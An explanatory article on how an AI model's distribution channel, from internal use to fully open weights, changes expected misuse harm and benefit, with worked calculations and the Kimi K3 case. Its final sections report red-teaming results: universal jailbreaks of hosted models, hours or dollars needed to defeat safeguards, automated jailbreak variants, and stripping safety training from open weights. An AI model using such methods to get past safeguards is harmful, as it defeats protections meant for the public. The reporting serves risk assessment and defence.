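# Open release or controlled access: how the way an AI model is distributed changes its expected risks and benefits

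## What are the ways of distributing an AI model?

An AI model is a program that a developer trains by having software process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers until the program gives useful answers. The developer then decides who can use the model and how. Some companies keep a model for their own staff. Others run it on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission. The options in between differ in who can use the model, who can alter it, who can monitor its use and whether the developer can withdraw it. The common labels "open" and "closed" leave out these differences.

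### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a model produces numbers called weights, or parameters. To run a language model, a computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This requires fast processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), with enough memory to hold the weights. Because people can copy the weights like any other file, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without anything further from the developer.

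Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and some methods reduce the computing power further by training only a small set of parameters. A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests.

A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights. Its other safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, limits on the number of requests and account bans, are applied on the servers that run the model. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the refusals, which further training can weaken, but none of the other safeguards.

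### The channels, from internal use to full publication

The usual ordering of the options comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), downloadable and fully open. Later that year, Brammer (2023) reworked the scale into seven levels in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She added the publication of a technical paper, which spreads know-how without the model, and separated downloads that require an application from those that do not. She also dropped staged release as a level, which makes sense because staging is a timetable for moving between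 levels, as in the standard example of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

A single scale still combines two of the developer's decisions, where to keep the weights and whom to give access. Solaiman treats the second decision separately, which explains why a hosted model can be available to fewer people than a downloadable one.

With internal use, the weights stay with the developer and only its employees, sometimes only one team, can run the model. Solaiman's examples are DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen, which the companies described publicly but did not release. Outsiders depend on samples the developer selects. Solaiman notes that these can be pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which reveal little about how a system depicts people.

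With hosted access for vetted users, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and lets approved people or organisations send requests. In a trusted-access programme, the provider gives these users capabilities that it withholds from the public. The provider can close an account at any time, but Solaiman points out that it cannot always tell whether an approved user has shared a password or screen with someone else.

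General hosted access lets anyone who signs up use the model through a website, an app or an API. The provider can log requests, slow down or block a user, and withdraw the whole model if someone discovers a new danger. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that the provider can also change the model behind an interface without notice, so a product or experiment that worked in March may behave differently in April.

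Hosted fine-tuning gives customers some control over a model's behaviour without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains an altered version and runs it. Brammer's scale does not include this channel. She describes API access as a way to stop users from modifying a model, although Solaiman had already listed fine-tuning through an API among the functions a provider can add. Hosted fine-tuning needs its own row because the customer can change the model while the provider still sees the training examples and the later requests.

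A gated download gives a copy of the weights to people who apply, register or accept terms of use. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers this way in February 2023, and Brammer reports that the weights leaked onto the open internet within a week of the first requests. Weights can also leak during a release planned in stages. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman and Brammer both still see some value in gating, which makes the weights harder to get and gives the developer some idea of who took a copy.

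Open weights do away with the application. The developer can count downloads, but it learns little about who made them or why.

A fully open release adds the training data, the code and the documentation. EleutherAI, a research collective, published its models GPT-J and GPT-Neo and their training dataset, the Pile. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, developed the multilingual model BLOOM in the open. The extra material helps people who want to check what a model learned from or build it again, but adds fairly little for those who only want to run or alter it.

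| Channel | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Who sees the use | Can the developer update or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Users whom the provider has approved | The developer | The provider | Yes, for one user or for all |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up and keeps to the terms | The developer | The provider | Yes, for one user or for all |
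| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers of the service | The developer, and customers within the options on offer | The provider, including the training examples | Yes, altered versions included |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, and anyone to whom a copy leaks | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever runs the copy | It can refuse new downloads and issue new versions; existing copies remain |
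| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power, and customers of any host | Anyone with enough computing power | Whoever runs the copy, whether user or host | It can issue new versions; existing copies remain |
| Fully open release | As for open weights | As for open weights; others can also retrain from the published data | Whoever runs the copy, whether user or host | It can issue new versions; existing copies remain |

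The largest change comes between the fourth and fifth rows. Brammer's ratings of the risk of malicious use rise more gradually: low for a closed model, low-medium for a plain API, medium for an API that exposes more of the model's workings, medium-high for downloads with or without a gate, and high for full openness. The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurement, based on research, interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group. The step from medium-high to high is also hard to defend. Brammer supports the high rating with an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, another Meta model. The researchers needed the model's weights to do this, and anyone who has downloaded a model has its weights, so if the experiment justifies a high rating for full openness, it also justifies one for open weights.

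Supporters and critics of open weights both start from this loss of control. Supporters point out that a clinic can run the model on patient records without sending them to another company, a researcher can repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same version, and a business can build on a model that no supplier can switch off. They add that power over AI spreads beyond a few rich companies, which Solaiman counts among the most prominent arguments for giving access. Critics answer that a fraudster gets the same freedom. Nobody can see his requests or close his account, and he can train away the model's refusals. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after publication, it cannot recall the copies. A licence cannot give the clinic privacy and deny it to the fraudster, because both get it by running the model on machines the developer doesn't control. The dispute is therefore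 largely about how much good and how much harm come from use that the developer can neither see nor stop, beyond what people could already do.

### Open weights and open source

In ordinary software, "open source" means roughly that the author publishes the human-readable code and lets anyone use, change and share it. Journalists and companies also apply the term to AI models, but it fits them badly. Publishing a model's weights, which are the product of training, does not reveal what data went into the model or how to make another one. A model can also fall short of open source if its licence restricts what people may do with it. Brammer gives the example of Llama 2, which Meta called open source although the licence required very large companies to pay and forbade anyone to train other models on it.

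Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, falls short in both ways. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, calls the model "open-weight". The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own site, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* accordingly describes K3 as not fully open source. Lv (2026), writing for the news service Yicai, more loosely calls it "open-source" in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* and reports a "modified MIT licence", a variant of a short, permissive licence common in software.

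Moonshot AI's modified licence for the K3 weights lets anyone run, alter, share and sell the model free of charge, but it adds two conditions. A business that sells access to models through an API needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The main restriction falls on large hosting companies, which matter a great deal for a model of this size.

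### Release and access

Publishing a model's weights settles who may use it, but some of those people may still lack the means to do so. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which concerns permission to use a model, from access, which concerns the practical ability to use it. They divide access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed. Technical usability covers the skill a person needs and how far a good interface can replace it. Utility concerns whether the published material serves its purpose; for instance, thin documentation limits what researchers can do with a model.

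Running the original version of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with open weights, requires about $300,000 worth of chips, according to figures from Solaiman and colleagues. The model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes of memory at the original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes if reduced to one byte each. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and costs about $25,000, so the original version needs 11 chips, or 12 to handle the longest texts it accepts. Servers and electricity cost extra. Through an API, they found, the same model cost $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million tokens of output. Smaller models need far less hardware, and a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with eight billion weights could run on a personal computer.

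A model with open weights can therefore reach fewer people than a closed one. Anyone with internet access can use a closed model that has a free website, including people with bad intentions and no technical training. A very large model with open weights may be legally available to everyone, but only a few thousand organisations, or fewer, may be able to run it.

Kimi K3 is the clearest recent case. Moonshot reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The company stores most of them in a compressed format of about half a byte each, which gives a file of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 terabytes. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, made up largely of 896 separate blocks of weights. It uses 16 of these blocks for any one token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but does not save much memory, because the next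 token may need different blocks and all of them have to be available.

An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 11 of them just to hold a 1.5-terabyte file. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, an article for the Japanese site ASCII, estimates that running K3 takes 12 to 16 such chips and that the whole installation costs 100 to 200 million yen. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind an open-source program for running models, K3 "can barely fit" in one of NVIDIA's newer DGX B300 servers and needs at least 16 chips of the preceding generation. Raymond concludes that running K3 at home is unrealistic for individuals, but that companies and research institutes could consider it.

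Most people who use K3 will therefore presumably do so on someone else's servers. Moonshot AI was the first to host the model, opening access on 16 July. Its launch post that day, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 27 July, and the company met that date. Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer the model at scale, and NVIDIA had it on its site by 20 August. This evidence does not include a count of who uses K3 and where.

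If the expectation is right, hosts will have much of the control that Moonshot gave up. A host can log requests, filter answers and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model can, but it may not do so. NVIDIA, for example, makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model. A customer whom one host turns away can also try another, or rent the hardware and run the model without a host. Hyperstack, a cloud company, described a run on 28 July, the day after publication, in which K3 was accepting requests eleven minutes after the software started. The price of the hardware is therefore a much greater barrier to curious individuals than to well-funded groups. Moonshot does not control that barrier. Soon after the release, volunteers on Hugging Face posted versions that they had compressed further, though Raymond notes that running the model locally still takes a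 great deal of GPU memory.

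## How does the channel enter the calculation of expected harm and benefit?

A developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing it needs to know how much more harm and how much more good publication would do. Industries with dangerous machinery, such as aviation and nuclear power, usually estimate expected harm by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should do the same by tracing each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe that harm is.

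For deliberate misuse, the path runs from a person with bad intentions, through access to the model, to a successful attack and the loss it causes. Multiplying along the path gives the expected harm from one class of actor in a year:

Expected harm = number of actors × share that obtain the capability × added chance of success × loss per success

To obtain the capability, an actor has to get the model to help with the harmful task. Someone who has an account but whose requests the provider blocks has not obtained it. The added chance of success is the chance with the model minus the chance without it. If a gang has a 3% chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 5% chance with it, the added chance is two percentage points.

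The calculation has to be done separately for each class of attacker, because a teenager and an intelligence service differ in every factor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that safety evaluations often leave the attacker undescribed, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes that developers record six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

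Expected benefit is calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of legitimate users by the share who can use the model and by what it adds to their work. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to another company gets no benefit from hosted access, but gets the full benefit if it can run the weights itself. Publishing the weights is the better choice when it adds more benefit than harm.

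### Which factors the channel changes

The channel has little effect on how many people want to commit fraud or build a weapon, although easy access may tempt a few more to try. Its largest effect is on the share of these people who obtain the capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open weights, and two of them, broader access and weak monitoring, directly raise this share. Hardware costs can lower it, as they do for a model the size of Kimi K3.

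The share in one class can also depend on what another class does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users cannot retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download or use through someone who hosts it. An estimate based only on what ordinary users can do for themselves will therefore be too low.

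Greater customisability, another of the five properties, affects the added chance of success because an attacker with the weights can train the model further on the harmful task. Tse and colleagues conclude that reviewers should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it, but can judge a hosted model as the provider runs it. The contrast is weaker where the provider sells fine-tuning, because customers can sometimes train away a hosted model's refusals too, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

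The loss from a single success depends mostly on the target and its defences, and very little on the channel. The channel does affect how many years the harm continues, and Kapoor and colleagues treat the inability to rescind access to open weights as a separate property. The clinic benefits from the remaining property, the ability to run and adapt the model locally.

### Marginal risk

So far the calculation treats the model as the only one in the world. An attacker whom one provider turns away may get the same help from a rival's model, a search engine or a textbook, in which case the refusal prevents nothing. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible. They adapt threat analysis from computer security into six steps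 for analysing each kind of misuse.

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, by which method and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something to that risk which the defences do not already handle.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
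6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first step sets the formula's classes of actor and kind of loss. The second and third steps describe the conditions an attacker faces without the new model. The fourth gives the change in the share and in the added chance of success, and the fifth allows for both to fall later as defences improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. A provider would also struggle to police this activity on a hosted model, because looking for security holes is ordinary work for defenders. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.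 People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users could fine-tune an open image generator to depict one particular person, and once someone shared the altered model, others needed little skill to use it. Some of these generators run on a phone, so it was no longer feasible to keep them out of circulation, but it was still feasible to crack down on the altered models and the images.

Such judgements go out of date. The first one dates from February 2024 and rests on a stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, and growing evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks. This does not show that open models caused the attacks, but anyone relying on the 2024 judgement would first need to repeat the six steps.

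Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study need not be flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that open models increase the risk. The review also explains some of the disagreement over open models. When a study shows that a language model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens, it describes a threat, and a critic who replies that the same facts are on the internet is describing the existing risk. Both can be right, but neither has measured how much the model adds to the existing risk.

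OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did comparably well, which suggests that the release added little. Yet Zhang also reports the study's conclusion that the release could add new biological capabilities. Test scores are only a proxy for the added chance of a successful attack, since answering questions is very different from carrying one out.

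### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the calculation depends on substitutes. Suppose 1,000 opportunists and 10 skilled groups would misuse a model. Among the opportunists, 5% obtain the capability under hosted access and 60% under open weights. The model adds 0.1 percentage points to an opportunist's annual chance of success, and each success costs society $10 million. Among the skilled groups, 50% obtain the capability under hosted access and all of them do under open weights. The model adds 2 percentage points to a skilled group's annual chance of success, and each success costs society $1 billion.

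Under hosted access, 50 opportunists have the capability. Multiplying 50 by 0.1% gives 0.05 expected successes a year, or $0.5 million in expected harm. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Class of actor | Expected yearly harm, hosted | Expected yearly harm, open | Added by opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opportunists | $0.5 million | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| 10 skilled groups | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
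| Total | $100.5 million | $206 million | $105.5 million |

Opening the model multiplies the harm from opportunists by twelve and doubles the harm from skilled groups, but skilled groups account for nearly all of the total increase. On these numbers, publication is justified only if open weights bring more than $105.5 million a year in benefits that hosted access does not. It would be enough for ten thousand organisations to each gain just over $10,550 a year.

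If the skilled groups already have substitutes as good as the open model, through theft, a foreign rival or their own work, all ten have the capability whichever channel the developer chooses. The second row is then $200 million in both columns, and opening adds only the $5.5 million from opportunists. The same ten thousand organisations would now need to gain $550 each to offset it. If a comparable open model is already public, the opportunists have the capability too, and opening adds nothing.

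If only some attackers have a substitute, open release still adds some expected harm. For example, if 90% of the skilled groups could get the capability anyway, opening the model adds $20 million in expected harm from them. The substitute also has to be as good for the attackers' task. Suppose the groups already use a rival's hosted model, which adds 2% to their chance of success, but could fine-tune open weights into something that adds 4%. Their expected harm then rises from $200 million to $400 million, even though they all had a substitute already. So anyone who argues that attackers can get the same thing elsewhere should specify which attackers can, and exactly what they can get.

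These figures are averages over many possible years, and most years would differ greatly from them. With open weights and ten groups acting independently, there is about an 82% chance that no skilled group succeeds in a given year, compared with about 90% with hosted access. A first year after publication with no such success would therefore be very weak evidence about which column applies.

Nobody has good measurements for most of these inputs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and to public goods and harms that are hard to price. The bottom row is therefore not a sound basis for a release decision. The calculation can still help locate a disagreement. Two people who argue about open weights in general may differ only over whether ten skilled groups already have an adequate substitute, and with these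 numbers the answer changes the result by $100 million a year.

### The value of being able to withdraw a model

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and omits dangers nobody has foreseen. The channel matters a great deal for those dangers because a developer who can withdraw a model can remedy a mistake. After publication, the closest substitute is for hosting sites to remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues say hinders casual users but not determined ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a separate term for the loss from copies that nobody can recall, so that it is not counted as everyday misuse.

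A second invented example shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. The model is useful for five years and brings 10 units of benefit a year if open, or 6 if hosted. With probability *q*, it proves dangerous and causes 100 units of harm a year. A provider that hosts the model discovers the danger during the first year and withdraws it, but if the weights are public, the harm continues for all five years.

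Publishing immediately brings a benefit of 50 over the five years, but causes 500 in harm if the model is dangerous. If the probability that it is dangerous is *q*, the expected value is 50 − 500*q*.

Hosting a safe model yields a benefit of 30. Hosting a dangerous one yields a benefit of 6 and causes harm of 100 over one year, after which the provider switches it off, so the net loss is 94. If the model is dangerous with probability *q*, the expected net benefit of hosting it is 30(1 − *q*) − 94*q* = 30 − 124*q*.

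The developer could also host the model for a year and publish it if nothing goes wrong. A safe model then brings 6 in the first year and 40 in the next four, and a dangerous one again loses 94. The expected value is 46(1 − *q*) − 94*q* = 46 − 140*q*.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Open at once | Always hosted | Hosted for a year, then opened if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 | 46 |
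| 1% | 45 | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| 5% | 25 | 23.8 | 39 |
| 10% | 0 | 17.6 | 32 |

Publishing at once beats permanent hosting when *q* is below about 5.3%, but it beats hosting for a year first only when *q* is below about 1.1%. That threshold is so low because waiting a year loses only 4 units if the model is safe and saves 356 if it is dangerous. Permanent hosting does worse than the year's wait at every value of *q* below 1, because both plans withdraw a dangerous model at the same moment, but permanent hosting gives up the benefits of opening a safe one.

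For a frontier model, present tests seem unable to give enough support for a claim that *q* is below 1.1%. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in the same month that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither remark includes an estimate of *q*, which may be tiny for a small model well behind the public state of the art.

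The example assumes that the danger is discovered within the first year, which favors waiting. If it is discovered only in the second year, the developer who waited has already published the weights, and the plan is worth 46 − 500*q*, which is worse than publishing at once for any value of *q*. Permanent hosting is then worth 30 − 218*q*, because the provider can still withdraw the model after two years of harm, and it is the best of the three plans when *q* is above about 7.1%. A short hosted period may therefore end before the danger is discovered. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, which is long enough to find only the dangers that appear very quickly.

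The calculation also assumes that the provider acts on what it learns, but a company that earns money from a model has reasons to doubt the first bad reports. If the provider has only a 50% chance of noticing the danger and withdrawing the model in the first year, and never does so later, then publishing at once is better than waiting when *q* is at most 2.2%, and better than permanent hosting when *q* is at most 10.6%.

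The third assumption makes hosting look worse because it sets the harm from a dangerous hosted model at the full 100 units for its first year, as though the provider had no filters. If filters and account bans cut that to 40, the limits fall from 5.3% to 4.6% and from 1.1% to just under 1%. The change is small because most of the harm from publication occurs in the four years after a provider would have switched the model off.

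Substitutes also matter here, because the 100 units must include only harm that would not happen without this model. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model at the start of year three, withdrawing the first model prevents one year of harm instead of four.

### Small increases that add up

In the first example, once a comparable open model was public, a second publisher could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the two classes of actor still caused expected harm of $206 million a year. Many critics of marginal risk start from results like this, where each publisher can justify its release by citing the previous one and nobody is accountable for the total. Suppose a developer allows itself any release that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the models already public. Ten releases that use the full allowance would all comply with the rule, yet together they would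 multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty would multiply it by 6.7.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning a year later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging each open release by comparison with the last, as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Marginal-risk claims are also weaker when a developer defends an open release on the ground that a hosted rival already offers the same capability, because the rival could withdraw its model while the published weights will remain available.

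Each developer can add little risk even when the total is large, and this can happen even if they don't act in sequence. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, one participant imagines three AI developers, each carrying an independent 80% risk. If the risk is of a catastrophe, any two of them together make it 96% likely, and the third raises that to 99.2%. Each can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Two developers who publish comparable models in the same week are in a similar position, since each can cite the other's release as a substitute for its own.

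Companies have begun to write this reasoning into their safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some frameworks let a company weaken its own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thinks that measuring marginal risk is sensible in general. However, a baseline made of competitors' models changes whenever the least careful competitor changes its protections.

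Still, the objection does not make the marginal figure false. If a comparable model is public and will stay public, withholding a second one prevents no harm and loses whatever good it would have done. A critic who still wants it withheld needs another argument, such as that restraint would influence other developers. The better reply to the objection is to use the marginal figure for the decision at hand and track the total alongside it.

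The second step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework already estimates the existing risk, so a reviewer can keep a running total by recording that estimate at every release. A reviewer could also measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models now available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the 10% example would show an increase of 159%.

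A running total needs a limit to compare it with. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators should set a stable level of tolerable risk before doing any marginal analysis. Ziosi and colleagues cite limits used in other industries. American aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. They also cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Like marginal risk analysis, this principle compares a new system with what already exists, but it permits no increase in risk, so small increases cannot build up.

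AI has nothing as settled. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the threshold for release. But a single developer is badly placed to do this for the whole field and has an obvious interest in the answer.

If the total passes the limit because of models that are already public, refusing the next comparable release will not bring it down. Tse and colleagues accept that the response then has to come from the wider ecosystem, and the 2025 report suggests that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. A limit on the total can prevent harm only while the capability is still out of public reach, so it most restricts whoever would publish that capability first. When each release goes a little beyond the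 last, it may be hard to identify that first release, but a fixed baseline at least gives reviewers a way to anticipate it.

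## How much control does hosted access give?

The worked example assumed that hosting would keep a model's dangerous abilities from 95% of opportunists and half of the skilled groups. A real provider gets near those figures only if defeating its safeguards takes more work than most attackers will put in. Since 2025, outside testers have measured that work for several leading hosted models. In one test, finding a reusable way past one model's safeguards cost an estimated $58, while the testers found no way past those of two other models.

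### The case for structured access

Companies have a commercial reason to host a model, since they can charge for its use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that hosting is also the best way to let many people use a model while limiting its dangerous uses, and gave the approach its name.

A file of model weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to withhold. Shevlane thinks this cannot work, because a person either knows too little to run the model or knows enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction and still get offensive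 replies.

Hosting lets people use a model without giving them the information behind it. The provider can apply two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls.

A developer can limit how its model is used by changing the model itself or by setting rules for access. To keep the model from diagnosing patients, it could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses. Turning customers away is far simpler, and the developer can change the rule later. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

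One objection to hosted access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not distribute that power. Each user could do as they like with the model but would have no say over what anyone else does with it. Only outside governance, such as regulation of who may have access to what, would give the public that say. This is a fair answer to the claim that open release makes AI democratic, but the companies would stay in charge until someone regulates them. The argument also shows only that hosting makes control possible, not that providers will use the controls or that the controls will work.

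### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a man wants to use a hosted model to write a program to break into a company's payroll system. He first needs an account. Asking only for an email address stops almost nobody. Checking his passport or company registration may deter him, and it lets the provider ban a known person. But the check can't show what he intends, and he may get past it with a borrowed or stolen account.

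The provider also limits how many requests an account can send. This slows down people who need many attempts or who want to train a copy of the model on its answers, although they can weaken the limit by using false accounts. The limit doesn't stop someone who needs only one good answer.

A filter then checks the request. Filters are often smaller AI models trained to recognise particular kinds of harm, and they can stop a plainly criminal request before the main model processes it. They are less reliable when a request could also have an honest use. A security tester hired by the payroll company to attempt the same break-in, for example, could send an almost identical request.

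If the request passes the filter, the main model may still refuse it. Developers can train the model to refuse requests on any subject they think to include, but training doesn't guarantee a refusal, and people keep finding ways around it. A second filter can check the answer before the user sees it, and some providers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. These checks can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. They are less likely to catch a user who combines several individually harmless answers into something harmful.

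Filters also raise false alarms, which limits how strict a provider can make them. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others will catch 95 harmful requests and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 530 is harmful. Blocking every flagged request would annoy thousands of customers a day, and an ordinary team couldn't read them all.

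The provider can later review its logs for evidence that no single request contains. By connecting requests sent over several weeks, it can notice that someone is using one account to help them move through a company's network. Providers have caught some attackers this way. However, review comes too late if a user needed only one answer, since they keep the text even if the provider bans them. Shevlane's separation of tool and information is incomplete here, because a model's answers are information too.

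After finding a weakness, the provider can update the safeguards for every user at once. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, told OpenAI and Google about weaknesses it had found in their models. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that both companies made fixes that improved later versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If no fix works, the provider can stop all further use by withdrawing the model, but it will be slow to do so because honest customers would lose access too.

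The steps are much more effective in combination. Suppose that one harmful request in ten gets past the filters, and that the model answers one in ten of those. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success, and a user who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans the user after ten blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 10%. If the user can easily open nine more accounts, it goes back up to 63%. So the value of a good filter depends partly on the identity check at the start.

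This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is often wrong. Testers call any method of getting past a model's safeguards a "jailbreak", and call it universal if it works on a wide range of harmful requests. Someone with a universal jailbreak will succeed on most requests instead of 1% of them, and can share the method with people who could never have found it themselves. Most of the published tests therefore measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

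### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, has run the longest series of tests. Its experts act as attackers and try to get answers that break the company's rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

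The amount of work varied greatly, though. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Its experts defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new method. Between the two releases, several companies had added layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

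Those figures come from one of the best-defended subjects. The institute usually found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute suggests that providers can defend a subject more easily if it has few legitimate uses, which makes sense because a strict filter then causes fewer false alarms. A strict filter for requests about dangerous pathogens affects few customers, but one for attacks on computer networks will block a good deal of ordinary security work.

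OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as having the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date", a comparison only with OpenAI's own earlier models. In a 2026 test covering cyberattacks, the UK institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

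FAR.AI has tried to replace such comparisons with a common measure. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four hosted models. Its software combined known types of jailbreak into very many variants and sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find one.

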